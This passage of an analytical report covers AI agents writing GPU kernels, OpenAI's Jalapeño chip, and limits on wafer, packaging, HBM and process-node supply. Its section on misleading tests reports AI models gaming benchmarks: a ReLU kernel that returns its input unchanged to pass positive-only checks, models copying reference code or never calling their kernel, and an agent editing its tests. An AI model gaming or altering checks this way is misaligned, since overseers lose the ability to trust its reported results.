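People can still help without writing any code. Oliaro and colleagues had an agent rewrite attention kernels while a person occasionally asked it short questions, such as whether a speedup was measurement noise. The person sent 162 messages, and the agent made about 11,500 tool calls. The kernels averaged 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times that of FlashAttention-4, but only 1.10 times the speed of FlashAttention-4 on input sizes taken from production. An earlier agent, with more tools but no human guidance, had stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. It used Opus 4.8, so a newer model might not need as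 many questions.

#### How the tests can mislead

KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 problems, made models look better at writing kernels than they were. It measured speed against PyTorch with a standard fast mode for matrix arithmetic switched off, and it checked answers using only positive inputs. One problem was to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which passed the test and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch.

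*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switched the fast mode on and added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller inputs. GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88, mostly because of the fairer baseline. The best model's kernels also used more memory than PyTorch in 28 percent of cases. These were May 2026 models that couldn't run their code before answering, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but they show how much a reported speedup can depend on the baseline.

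Some models also cheat by copying the reference code or by writing a kernel and never calling it, according to *Dr. Kernel* (2026). AMD had to stop its own kernel-writing agent from editing the tests. Ordinary bugs also get past the checks. When Chen and colleagues retested Fable 5.1's 38 single-size kernels, four failed, although the agent had built its own correctness checks for all of them.

Agents' skill on Nvidia's chips may not transfer to other chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same 110 tasks on six hardware platforms, with 30 minutes for each. One agent solved 87 percent on Nvidia and 25 percent on chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese company. Models are trained on far more code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, than for rarer chips.

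A company can make up for this by giving its own documentation to the agent. Meta did so with *KernelEvolve* (2025), which produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of calculation and hardware that Meta tested, some of which used Meta's own accelerators. Development time fell from weeks to hours. Previously, a single missing kernel could force Meta to run part of a model on other machines, which added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay.

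### Jalapeño's software

OpenAI had no software for Jalapeño. Its engineers program the chip in Gluon, OpenAI's language for kernels, and serve models with an engine called Teacup. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long. In their account of the chip, Shan and colleagues report that people were closely involved in writing the early kernels, but Codex later took over more of the work. Without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers, Codex wrote kernels for DeepSeek R1 that handle a type of attention the company had never implemented.

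OpenAI says the team got three open-weight models that weren't in the original plan running at high performance within two months. The team also designed the chip to behave predictably so that AI could program it more easily. On selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. If those parts took half the running time, a 1.8-fold gain would make the whole model about 1.3 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

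On InferenceX, OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems:

| Model | Compared with | Peak throughput per kilowatt | Reduction in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times higher | 1.7-fold |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times higher | 3.6-fold |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times higher | 3.4-fold |

The throughput figures use each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Per chip, the GB300 is about 20 percent faster on DeepSeek R1, at roughly 16,500 tokens a second against 13,700. Performance per watt matters more to OpenAI because it is short of data center power. Rated chip power excludes the power used by the rest of the data center, but Shan and colleagues also found Jalapeño ahead per watt when they included it.

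OpenAI supplied the numbers, though SemiAnalysis staff watched the InferenceX runs in its lab. The tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000. AMD's chips had looked better on this kind of workload than on AgentX. Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño.

They also consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison than Blackwell, since both Rubin and Jalapeño use HBM4. Jalapeño outperformed Rubin's July results per megawatt too, but engineers were still improving the software for both chips. Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks.

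### How long CUDA will remain a barrier

Some people expect CUDA to protect Nvidia for years, because a rival has to match thousands of features that customers already rely on. Others think AI agents will remove that barrier before anyone can build enough factories. After seeing Jalapeño, Shan and colleagues wrote that the CUDA moat was "potentially dead".

For a buyer that runs a few models of its own, they are probably right. Tom Brown, who leads Anthropic's computing, said he used Claude to get the company's internal serving software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. Getting software to run is much easier than making it fast and reliable, but even the two months OpenAI took for three models is shorter than the 14 to 20 weeks a foundry needs to process advanced wafers. According to AMD, OpenAI also had several months to prepare its software on AMD's new Helios racks before the racks'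 planned deployment.

Such a buyer needs kernels only for its own models, and can write a separate one for each input size it uses often. On this task, Fable 5.1's kernels averaged 1.18 times the speed of the reference kernels. A seller's customers use many models and input sizes, which is closer to the task on which Fable 5.1's kernels averaged 0.71 times the reference speed.

Google and Amazon made AI chips that don't rely on CUDA before AI could write good kernels. They could do this because neither chip had to run every customer's code well to be worth making. Google writes the compiler for its TPUs and uses them for its own Gemini models. Anthropic is a major user of Amazon's Trainium and writes some of its own kernels for it.

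OpenAI has now also agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts. This suggests they don't expect software problems to stop them from using the chips, although AMD is also offering OpenAI valuable stock incentives and plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

A company that sells to many customers has a harder job. Its chips have to work with PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, and with whatever model comes out next. Software features that work separately can also fail when combined. Until March 2026, one way of spreading DeepSeek R1 across AMD servers gave wrong answers to almost every question on a standard math test. Nvidia can use the same AI agents as its rivals, and those agents have been trained more on CUDA than on rivals' software.

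Agents also need chips to test their code on. Suppose a seller needs 6,000 kernels, and each takes the resources used by the agent that stalled in Oliaro and colleagues' study. That agent's model ran for 62 hours and cost $660 in fees, and the agent timed its code on four GPUs. At that rate, the fees would total about $4 million, which is small for a chipmaker, but the work would take up to 1.5 million GPU-hours, the equivalent of running about 2,000 GPUs for a month.

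AMD already has this problem. Shan, Nishball and Xie report that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal software development, and that engineers now compete with their own agents for GPUs. The MI455X, the GPU in the Helios racks, makes the shortage worse because its instruction set differs from the MI355X's, so AMD has to test its software on both. AMD had planned to have automated tests of vLLM and SGLang running on the new chip by July 2026, but postponed this to October.

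## Manufacturing capacity as the limit on supply

A company with a finished design, working software and waiting customers can still make only as many accelerators as its suppliers have capacity for. Leading-edge wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

### The three scarce inputs

| Input | Who makes it | Who else wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometers) | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Makers of phone, PC and networking chips |
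| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, almost alone | Almost nobody outside AI |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Almost nobody outside AI |

An accelerator needs all three, and its design fixes how much of each. The number a company can make is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

accelerators = min(wafers × good dies per wafer, CoWoS wafers × good packages per wafer, HBM stacks / stacks per accelerator)

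For an accelerator with two logic dies, the first number is halved. The input that gives the smallest number limits production. For example, a company with enough wafers for 1.1 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.05 million and enough memory for 1 million can make only 1 million. Extra wafers or packaging would not increase output, and 10 percent more memory would increase it by only 5 percent, because packaging would then become the limit.

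Companies don't publish these three numbers, so outsiders have to rely on clues. If memory is the limiting input, for example, finished logic dies pile up. Customers also pay more for whichever input is scarce, sign longer contracts for it or offer to finance new production lines.

The share of each input that AI companies already use is another clue, mainly to how hard it would be for them to get more. If they use a tenth of the world's leading-edge wafers, they can outbid phone makers for some of the rest, but if they use nearly all the HBM, they can only take it from one another or wait for new factories.

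### Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimated how many wafers, packages and HBM stacks went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It inferred the number of chips each company sold, mostly from revenue, and adjusted for inventory. It then used each chip's die size, yield and memory to calculate the inputs needed.

To estimate the total supply of wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result to include other foundries. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the market's size, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it used analysts' estimates of monthly capacity because TSMC publishes no figures. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

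It found that in 2025 the four companies used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives nearly the same figure for logic, about 11 percent, but a lower one for CoWoS, roughly 80 to 85 percent.

The two CoWoS figures mostly describe different periods. The higher one covers a full year of packaging, from about November 2024 to November 2025. The lower one describes the situation after TSMC had expanded, while in late 2024 and early 2025 the four companies took nearly everything. Suppose they took 98 percent in the first half of the year and 85 percent in the second. On Epoch AI's capacity estimates, about 42 percent of the year's packaging happened in the first half, so the average would be

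0.42 × 98% + 0.58 × 85% = about 90%

Epoch AI also treated Google's and Amazon's inventories differently in the two calculations, which may account for some of the gap.

The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI breaks the cost down as follows:

| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 | Range for late 2025 |
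|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% | 60–67% |
| CoWoS packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 10–16% |
| Other parts, such as substrates | 15% | 10% | 8–10% |

AI design tools are used almost entirely on the logic die, which is what most people mean by "the chip". The logic die makes up about an eighth of the component cost. That cost excludes racks, networking and the data center, so the die is an even smaller share of what a working system costs.

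### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the first of the three to hold back production. At the end of 2023, TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month, far too few to meet the growing demand for AI chips. Its monthly capacity reached 35,000 to 40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025.

As the packaging shortage eased, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the limit. Newer accelerators carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice the H200's 141. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45 percent at the start of 2024 to over 75 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that large customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines for them.

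The offers to finance new lines are better evidence of a shortage than the jump in the four companies' share of HBM in early 2025. Companies don't usually pay for a supplier's factory when they can get enough from the existing ones. The jump came after Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM in late 2024 and new US export controls had then shut them out of the market. That raised the American companies' share, but it also left more memory for them to buy.

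Logic wafers were a less strict limit in both years because, although they were in heavy use, AI companies could get more by outbidding other customers. That becomes harder as AI companies take a larger share of the supply. If their wafer use doubled every year from 11 percent of supply in 2025, and supply grew by the 14 percent a year that SEMI forecasts, they would need 59 percent of it by 2028. Nvidia, the largest buyer, is also moving to 3-nanometer wafers for Rubin, and Apple and others want those wafers too.

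### Whether memory or wafers bind now

By mid-2026 some analysts thought memory was clearly a tighter limit than packaging. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, published in July, cites forecasts that CoWoS capacity would reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and that the shortfall would shrink from 20 percent to 10 percent. It argues that the deciding factors now are which memory makers Nvidia has certified and how much Nvidia buys from each. Nvidia certified three suppliers of HBM4 for Rubin in June, but SK Hynix was estimated early on to have 60 to 70 percent of the orders.

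The HBM shortage seems to come from limited manufacturing capacity as well as too few certified suppliers. On October 28, SK Hynix said that customers had asked for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Customers who expect to get only part of an order often ask for more than they need, so the true shortfall is probably smaller. Prices are harder to inflate this way, and *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that the price of HBM could more than double in 2027.

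TSMC's statements suggest wafers are just as short. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of all three. At a groundbreaking in Arizona on December 4, Wei told customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that he jokingly blamed the toolmakers ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research.

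The fact that TSMC and the memory makers are sold out doesn't show which input limits the supply of accelerators. Phone makers would buy any 3-nanometer wafers that AI companies couldn't use, so TSMC's lines would be full even if memory were the limit. Memory makers can use much of their equipment to make ordinary memory, which is also scarce, so they would be sold out even if wafers were the limit.

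The concessions a company makes to get an input are better evidence of what limits its output. Nexithon Technologies, a blog and so a weak source, reports that Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth it required for Vera Rubin by 13 percent so that more HBM4 would qualify. Nvidia would hardly accept slower memory unless it was short of memory, so HBM probably limits its output, or did when it made that decision. A company with a generous memory contract but a small wafer allocation would be limited by wafers instead.

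Broadcom, which helps Google, OpenAI and others make their chips, has named several limits in the past few months. In September its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts, "We can ship significantly more," but wondered whether customers could deploy the chips in time, according to Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*. His forecast accounted for both the supply of parts and the availability of data center sites. In October he said Broadcom was overcoming its wafer and memory shortages and that capital would be the biggest constraint, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*.

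By December 4, Broadcom had also identified optical components and printed circuit boards as limits, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). Optical parts carry data between racks, and every accelerator needs a board, so a shortage of either can leave finished chips unused. Wei had said in June that supply "restrictions are everywhere", according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026).

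Companies try to buy inputs in matching amounts, since spare wafers are useless without memory. Several inputs can therefore run short at nearly the same time, and easing one shortage may raise output by only a few percent before another limits it.

### How long new capacity takes

| What the supplier adds | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| CoWoS lines | 1 year |
| Machines for an existing clean room | 1–2 years, or more for orders not yet placed |
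| A new memory factory | 2–3 years, then the ramp |
| A new leading-edge logic factory | 3–5 years |

These are rough estimates for today's market, in which suppliers of machines have long queues.

Packaging capacity has grown fastest because packaging uses simpler machines and its features are far larger than those on a logic die. TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity each year since 2024. It plans to reach 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, twice the level expected for the end of 2026, according to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026). Some packaging orders are also going to other companies, such as Amkor and UMC.

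Logic factories take much longer. TSMC announced in December 2022 that it had started building its second Arizona factory, and it now aims to begin volume production of 3-nanometer chips there in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC has given no production date for the fifth factory, but if it also takes nearly five years, production would begin in 2031. TSMC builds factories faster in Taiwan than in Arizona.

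A finished factory building also can't produce chips until engineers have installed and qualified the machines. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, expects demand to exceed its supply in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML had already planned to raise output by 30 percent in 2028 and may raise it further, and that customers are discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker that decides today to order more EUV machines may therefore have to wait until 2029 or 2030 to get them. The toolmakers say they are also short of parts.

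Memory is also in short supply. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, about a third more than in 2025, but still warns that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company benefits from such warnings because worried customers sign long contracts, which already cover more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. But buyers seem to believe the warnings, since memory makers across the industry had allocated much of their 2027 output by August (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*).

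A chip that a company starts designing now will reach volume production in about three years, so some of the factories that will make it are already under construction. Finishing the design a year sooner wouldn't make those factories open any earlier.

### What a 10 percent smaller logic die gains

Suppose a company has 10,000 wafers for the year and gets 60 good dies from each. Each accelerator uses one die, so the company can make 600,000 accelerators. AI tools then help its engineers cut the die's area by 10 percent without changing its speed or memory.

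Each wafer now holds 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as many dies, which gives the company about 66.7 good dies per wafer. If the supply of wafers limits production, the company makes 667,000 accelerators, 11 percent more than before.

Shrinking a die fits more dies on each wafer, and each die is less likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of dies without defects is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, shrinking a die from 8 to 7.2 square centimeters raises that share from 45 to 49 percent. It also fits about 11 percent more dies on each wafer, so the two effects together would give 20 percent more working chips. But companies sell most defective accelerators with the bad sections switched off, so the real gain would be closer to 11 percent.

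If HBM supply is the limit, the company still makes 600,000 accelerators. It needs only 9,000 wafers for them and can use the other 1,000 for other products, such as networking chips.

If packaging capacity is the limit, the gain in supply depends on how much of the package the logic die covers. If logic covers half the area and memory covers the rest, the package could shrink by up to 5 percent, which would allow about 5 percent more accelerators.

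| Binding input | Accelerators after the redesign | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 667,000 | 11% |
| CoWoS packaging | Up to 632,000 | Up to 5% |
| HBM | 600,000 | None |

All of these gains end when another input runs short. If the company is short of wafers but has only 4 percent more memory than it needs, the smaller die will let it make at most 4 percent more accelerators.

The cost saving is small in every case. Logic makes up about 13 percent of component cost, so making the die 10 percent cheaper saves 1.3 percent, or between 1.0 and 1.6 percent over Epoch AI's range. That is about $700 million of the $52 billion that the four companies spent in 2025. If HBM prices doubled and nothing else changed, logic's share would fall to about 8 percent and the saving to 0.8 percent.

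A real redesign may shrink only part of the die. AI helped OpenAI cut the area of the matrix engine in its Jalapeño chip by 10 percent. If the engine takes up 30 percent of the die, the whole die shrinks by 3 percent, which would yield about 3 percent more chips if wafer supply is what limits production.

### When design adds computing power

When manufacturing capacity is fixed, a year's production adds computing power equal to the amount of the input that limits production, multiplied by the computing power each unit of that input provides. A better design helps if it raises either number.

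This means more work per square millimeter of silicon when wafers are the limit, and more work per gigabyte of memory when HBM is. In the example, the engineers could keep the die at its old size and fill the freed area with more arithmetic units. The company would still make 600,000 accelerators, but each could do up to 11 percent more arithmetic if its power supply and cooling allowed. The extra arithmetic would help with training and with serving many users at once, but would do little for work that already leaves the arithmetic units waiting for memory. To speed up that work, designers need to move less data, for example by using smaller number formats or keeping more data on the logic die.

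By lowering the bandwidth requirement for Rubin, Nvidia accepts less memory bandwidth per chip in exchange for more chips. If a job is limited entirely by memory bandwidth, each chip does 13 percent less work, so Nvidia needs 1/0.87 = 1.15 times as many chips to match the original total output. For jobs limited by arithmetic, every extra chip increases total output because the lower bandwidth doesn't slow the work.

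If customers run out of power or data center space first, the area of the die matters much less than its performance per watt.

Faster design changes neither number. It lets the company switch to a better chip sooner, but switching early adds computing power only if the new chip does more work per unit of the input that limits production. If that input is HBM, and the new accelerator does twice the work of the old one but needs twice the memory, the company can make only half as many, so switching early adds no computing power.

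A company that finishes designs quickly may also win capacity from others. Chen reports that Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, got more 3-nanometer capacity after it increased its tapeouts. Since TSMC's lines are full, this leaves fewer wafers for other customers.

Fast design can raise the total supply of accelerators when it lets a company use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. For example, Intel is offering its EMIB-T packaging for custom chips from companies such as Google and Amazon. Moving a chip from CoWoS to EMIB-T means redesigning the package and often part of the die, and AI agents could make it affordable to prepare both versions. The second version would still need its own masks and tests, and it would add accelerators only if the company could also get enough memory for them.

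## Developing a new manufacturing process

When wafers or electricity are scarce, a company can get more computing power by moving to a newer process node, whose transistors are smaller and use less power. But in July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a node such as the company's A14, building the factories for it and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026). AI agents could do some of the research faster, but much of the time is spent waiting for test wafers.

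### From simulation to production

Process engineers first choose a transistor structure. TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A use gate-all-around transistors, which leak less current because the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel that carries it. Engineers test such ideas in simulation before spending tens of millions of dollars on silicon experiments, according to Wong and colleagues. One program predicts the transistor's shape from a recipe of etching, deposition and other steps. A second uses that shape to predict how much current will flow and how much will leak.

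The foundry then makes test structures and small test chips to find out where the simulations were wrong. Many test chips are mostly memory, because a memory array repeats one cell millions of times and engineers can use the address of a failed cell to see where to look for the fault.

Chip designers get the results in successive versions of the PDK:

| PDK version | What it is based on | What designers do with it |
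|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Simulation only | Explore architectures, if they are among the foundry's closest partners |
| 0.5 | Early test wafers and test chips | Start real design, usually with test chips |
| 0.9 | Full measurements across voltages, temperatures and manufacturing variations | Design products with nearly final rules |
| 1.0 | Complete, production-ready models and cell libraries | Tape out products |

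A process can reach PDK 1.0 before most of its chips work. The foundry then begins risk production, making real products before it has finished proving the process. Engineers keep removing causes of defects during risk production and as output increases afterward.

### Intel 18A and TSMC's nodes

The history of Intel's 18A process is unusually well documented. The PDK dates below come from Wong and colleagues. Intel (2024) announced that the first products had powered on. TweakTown's *Intel 'struggles' with next-gen Panther Lake CPUs* gives the date of risk production, and TechSpot reported the change to the volume schedule.

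| Date | Milestone | Months since the first row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Early customers have PDK 0.3 and are designing test chips | 0 |
| March 2023 | Lead customers have an engineering release of PDK 0.5 | 6 |
| September 2023 | PDK 0.9 is nearly ready and many test chips are in the factory | 12 |
| July 2024 | Intel releases PDK 1.0 | 22 |
| August 2024 | Intel says its first two 18A products, Panther Lake and Clearwater Forest, have powered on | 23 |
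| April 2025 | Intel announces risk production | 31 |
| Late 2025 | High-volume production, which Intel had planned for the middle of the year | 37–39 |
| January 2026 | Intel launches Panther Lake, a laptop processor | 40 |

Panther Lake was running about a month after PDK 1.0 came out. Its wafers would have needed three or four months in the factory, so Intel's designers must have taped out the first version using an earlier PDK. Even though chip design overlapped with process development, 18 of the 40 months came after PDK 1.0.

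TSMC began volume production of N3 at the end of 2022 and of N2 in late 2025. Its A16 process is due to follow in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026). A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front, but it changes N2's transistors and cell layouts as little as possible.

Intel brought gate-all-around transistors and backside power into volume production at the same time, in its 18A process. Making two big changes at once gives engineers more possible causes to rule out when a test wafer fails. Insiders quoted by TechSpot said Intel had taken on too much risk at once, and one compared the effort to a "Hail Mary."

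Intel's next node, 14A, uses second versions of both technologies. Intel released PDK 0.9 in October 2026, and *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026) says the company has checked the PDK's rules and models against real test chips. Intel plans risk production in the second half of 2027 and high volume in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Risk production would then start 9 to 14 months after PDK 0.9, compared with about 19 months for 18A.

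### How many experiments fit in a year

A process engineer who changes an early step may not know the full effect until the wafer is finished. At the pace calculated earlier, a wafer of chips with 80 mask layers takes 17 weeks. If the team then needs four weeks to measure the wafers, work out what went wrong and choose the next change, one learning cycle takes 21 weeks. About two and a half cycles fit in a year, and about eight fit in the 40 months Intel took to get from PDK 0.3 to launch.

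| Speed of a full pass | Cycles a year with 4 weeks of analysis | Cycles a year with 1 week of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks (ordinary) | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 9 weeks (the best pace at established factories) | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 15 days (Rapidus's target for hot lots) | 8.5 | 17 |

Faster analysis therefore helps much more in a fast factory. At the ordinary pace, cutting three weeks of analysis adds less than half a cycle a year. If Rapidus meets its target, the same cut would nearly double the number of cycles.

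Engineers can also avoid full passes by running short loops, in which a wafer goes through only the steps under study, such as those that form a few wiring layers, and then straight to an electrical test. A loop of eight layers takes about 12 days, so with a week of analysis after each loop, engineers can run about 19 in sequence in a year. But a short loop can't show how the rest of the process affects the part under study. For example, heat from later steps can change transistors made in earlier steps.

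Engineers can also save time by running experiments in parallel. A batch of 25 wafers can test five recipes on five wafers each, and a team that starts a batch every week gets 52 sets of results a year. But the team starts about 17 more batches before the results of the first come back. Parallel experiments therefore help engineers quickly find the best of several known options, but they help less when engineers need one result to decide what to try next.

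### Yield learning

Most of the work after PDK 1.0 goes into raising yield. The simple formula used earlier for the share of dies without defects, with D defects per square centimeter and a die of area A, is

Y = exp(−D × A)

It assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that any defect ruins the die.

The largest die that today's machines can print measures 26 by 33 millimeters, or about 8.6 square centimeters. Large accelerator dies come close to this, while many phone and laptop dies are nearer to one square centimeter.

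| Defects per square centimeter (D) | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

Mature nodes typically have between 0.1 and 0.2 defects per square centimeter, according to TechSpot. A wafer has room for about 65 accelerator dies of 8 square centimeters, of which about 13 are defect-free at a density of 0.2 and 29 at 0.1. Halving the defect density therefore more than doubles the output of defect-free accelerators, but it raises the output of small dies by only about a tenth. This is one reason makers of phone chips usually adopt a new node before makers of large accelerators do.

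Chip designers can compensate for some of the defects in an immature process. If a die with one defect still works once the damaged section is switched off, the share of usable dies is exp(−DA) × (1 + DA), where D is the defect density and A is the die area. That share is 52 percent at a density of 0.2 and 81 percent at 0.1. Designers can also split the chip into smaller dies, test each one and package only the good ones. AMD's MI455X has 12 logic dies and already uses a 2-nanometer process for some of them, while Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometer process.

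The formula leaves out some causes of failure. A die with no defects can still be too slow or use too much power, and a flaw in a mask or recipe can spoil the same spot on every die. Defects also tend to cluster, so several may fall on one die and ruin only that die. This usually makes the real yield higher than the formula predicts.

Sources told Reuters that only about 5 percent of Panther Lake chips, which Intel makes on its 18A process, met the company's specifications in late 2024 and about 10 percent in summer 2025, according to TweakTown. In November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the yield was "now at 70%", but *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) notes that he didn't say which measure he meant. A 70 percent yield on a die of 1 square centimeter implies a defect density of 0.36 per square centimeter. At that density, only 6 percent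 of dies of 8 square centimeters would be free of defects. But TechSpot had reported in July that analysts thought 18A's defect density was probably near the low end of the range for mature nodes, so some of the other 30 percent of dies may have failed for reasons other than defects.

Intel's John Pitzer said in November 2025 that yield on a new process improves by about 7 percent a month on average, and that Panther Lake was now improving at that rate, according to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*. If he meant 7 percentage points a month, a yield of 10 percent would reach 70 percent in about 9 months. If he meant that each month's yield is 1.07 times the last, it would take about 29 months. The reported figures for 18A are about 16 months apart, which fits neither reading, perhaps because Intel and the Reuters sources counted different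 things.

### What a new node gains

TSMC reports how much each new node improves on the previous one, either as higher speed at the same power or as lower power at the same speed.

| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Higher speed | Or lower power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Spring 2020 | N7 | 15% | 30% |
| N3 | End of 2022 | N5 | 10–15% | 25–30% |
| N2 | Late 2025 | N3E, an improved N3 | 10–15% | 25–30% |
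| A16 | Due in late 2026 | N2P, an improved N2 | 8–10% | 15–20% |

TSMC's N5 came two years after N7, N3 more than two and a half years after N5, and N2 three years after N3. A14 is due in 2028 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*), so the interval between full nodes will probably stay at about three years. A16 comes only a year after N2, but it is a variant of the same generation and offers smaller gains than a full node.

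The energy efficiency gain from each full node has shrunk only slightly, but nodes now take longer to arrive, so the annual rate of improvement has fallen by almost half. N5 cut power by 30 percent compared with N7, which lets a chip do 1/0.7 = 1.43 times the work with the same energy. That gain took two years, or about 20 percent a year. N2's gain was about 1.38 times over three years, or 11 percent a year.

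Transistors have also almost stopped getting cheaper. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that the cost of a transistor fell by 38 percent from 12 to 7 nanometers, 16 percent from 7 to 5, and only 4 percent from 5 to 3. A wafer became 2.6 times as expensive over those three steps, which offset part of the gain in density.

Running AI models gains less from a new node than the transistors do, because part of the work is limited by memory bandwidth. The same article estimates this with a version of Amdahl's law. Suppose arithmetic takes up 64 percent of the running time on the old chip, waiting for memory bandwidth 26 percent and other delays 10 percent. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometers could make the arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast, since more units fit on the die and each runs faster. The other delays might shrink by a factor of 2.6, but the memory bandwidth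 stays the same, so

speedup = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

That is about 1.4 times for each of the three node steps. From 7 to 3 nanometers, the article's best case is 1.45 times, or about 1.2 times per step. The model was somewhat optimistic when the researchers tested it on two real Nvidia GPUs. It also leaves out improvements in HBM, which new accelerators usually adopt along with a new node.

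### What cheap research labor could change

AI agents could save time in process development by better predicting how a test wafer will turn out before the foundry makes it. They can run far more simulations than a human team and compare the results with data from every earlier test wafer. Predictions are hardest for new materials and structures, for which the foundry has the fewest measurements. Simulation is therefore more likely to eliminate some test wafers than all of them.

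Agents could also choose better experiments. If five machine settings each have three possible values, there are 3^5 = 243 combinations, but each lot has only 25 wafers. A model that predicts which combinations are hopeless or redundant lets the team learn more from each pass.

Defect diagnosis is a third use. Engineers have to connect inspection images, electrical tests and machine records to find which of hundreds of steps caused a fault. Intel's experience suggests that expertise matters in diagnosis. According to 電腦王阿達, Tan said 18A's yield was "pretty bad" when he took over, and he brought in help from PDF Solutions, which specializes in yield analysis, and KLA, which makes inspection machines. By May 2026 Tan was reporting monthly improvements of 7 to 8 percent, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). But that is only about the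 industry average Pitzer had given, and yield usually rises during a ramp anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much time AI could save. Eight cycles of 21 weeks take 168 weeks, or about 39 months. If better simulation removed two cycles and faster diagnosis cut the analysis in the others from four weeks to one, the remaining six would take 108 weeks, or about 25 months, which is about 1.6 times faster. If AI made the analysis instant but removed no cycles, the eight cycles would still take 136 weeks.

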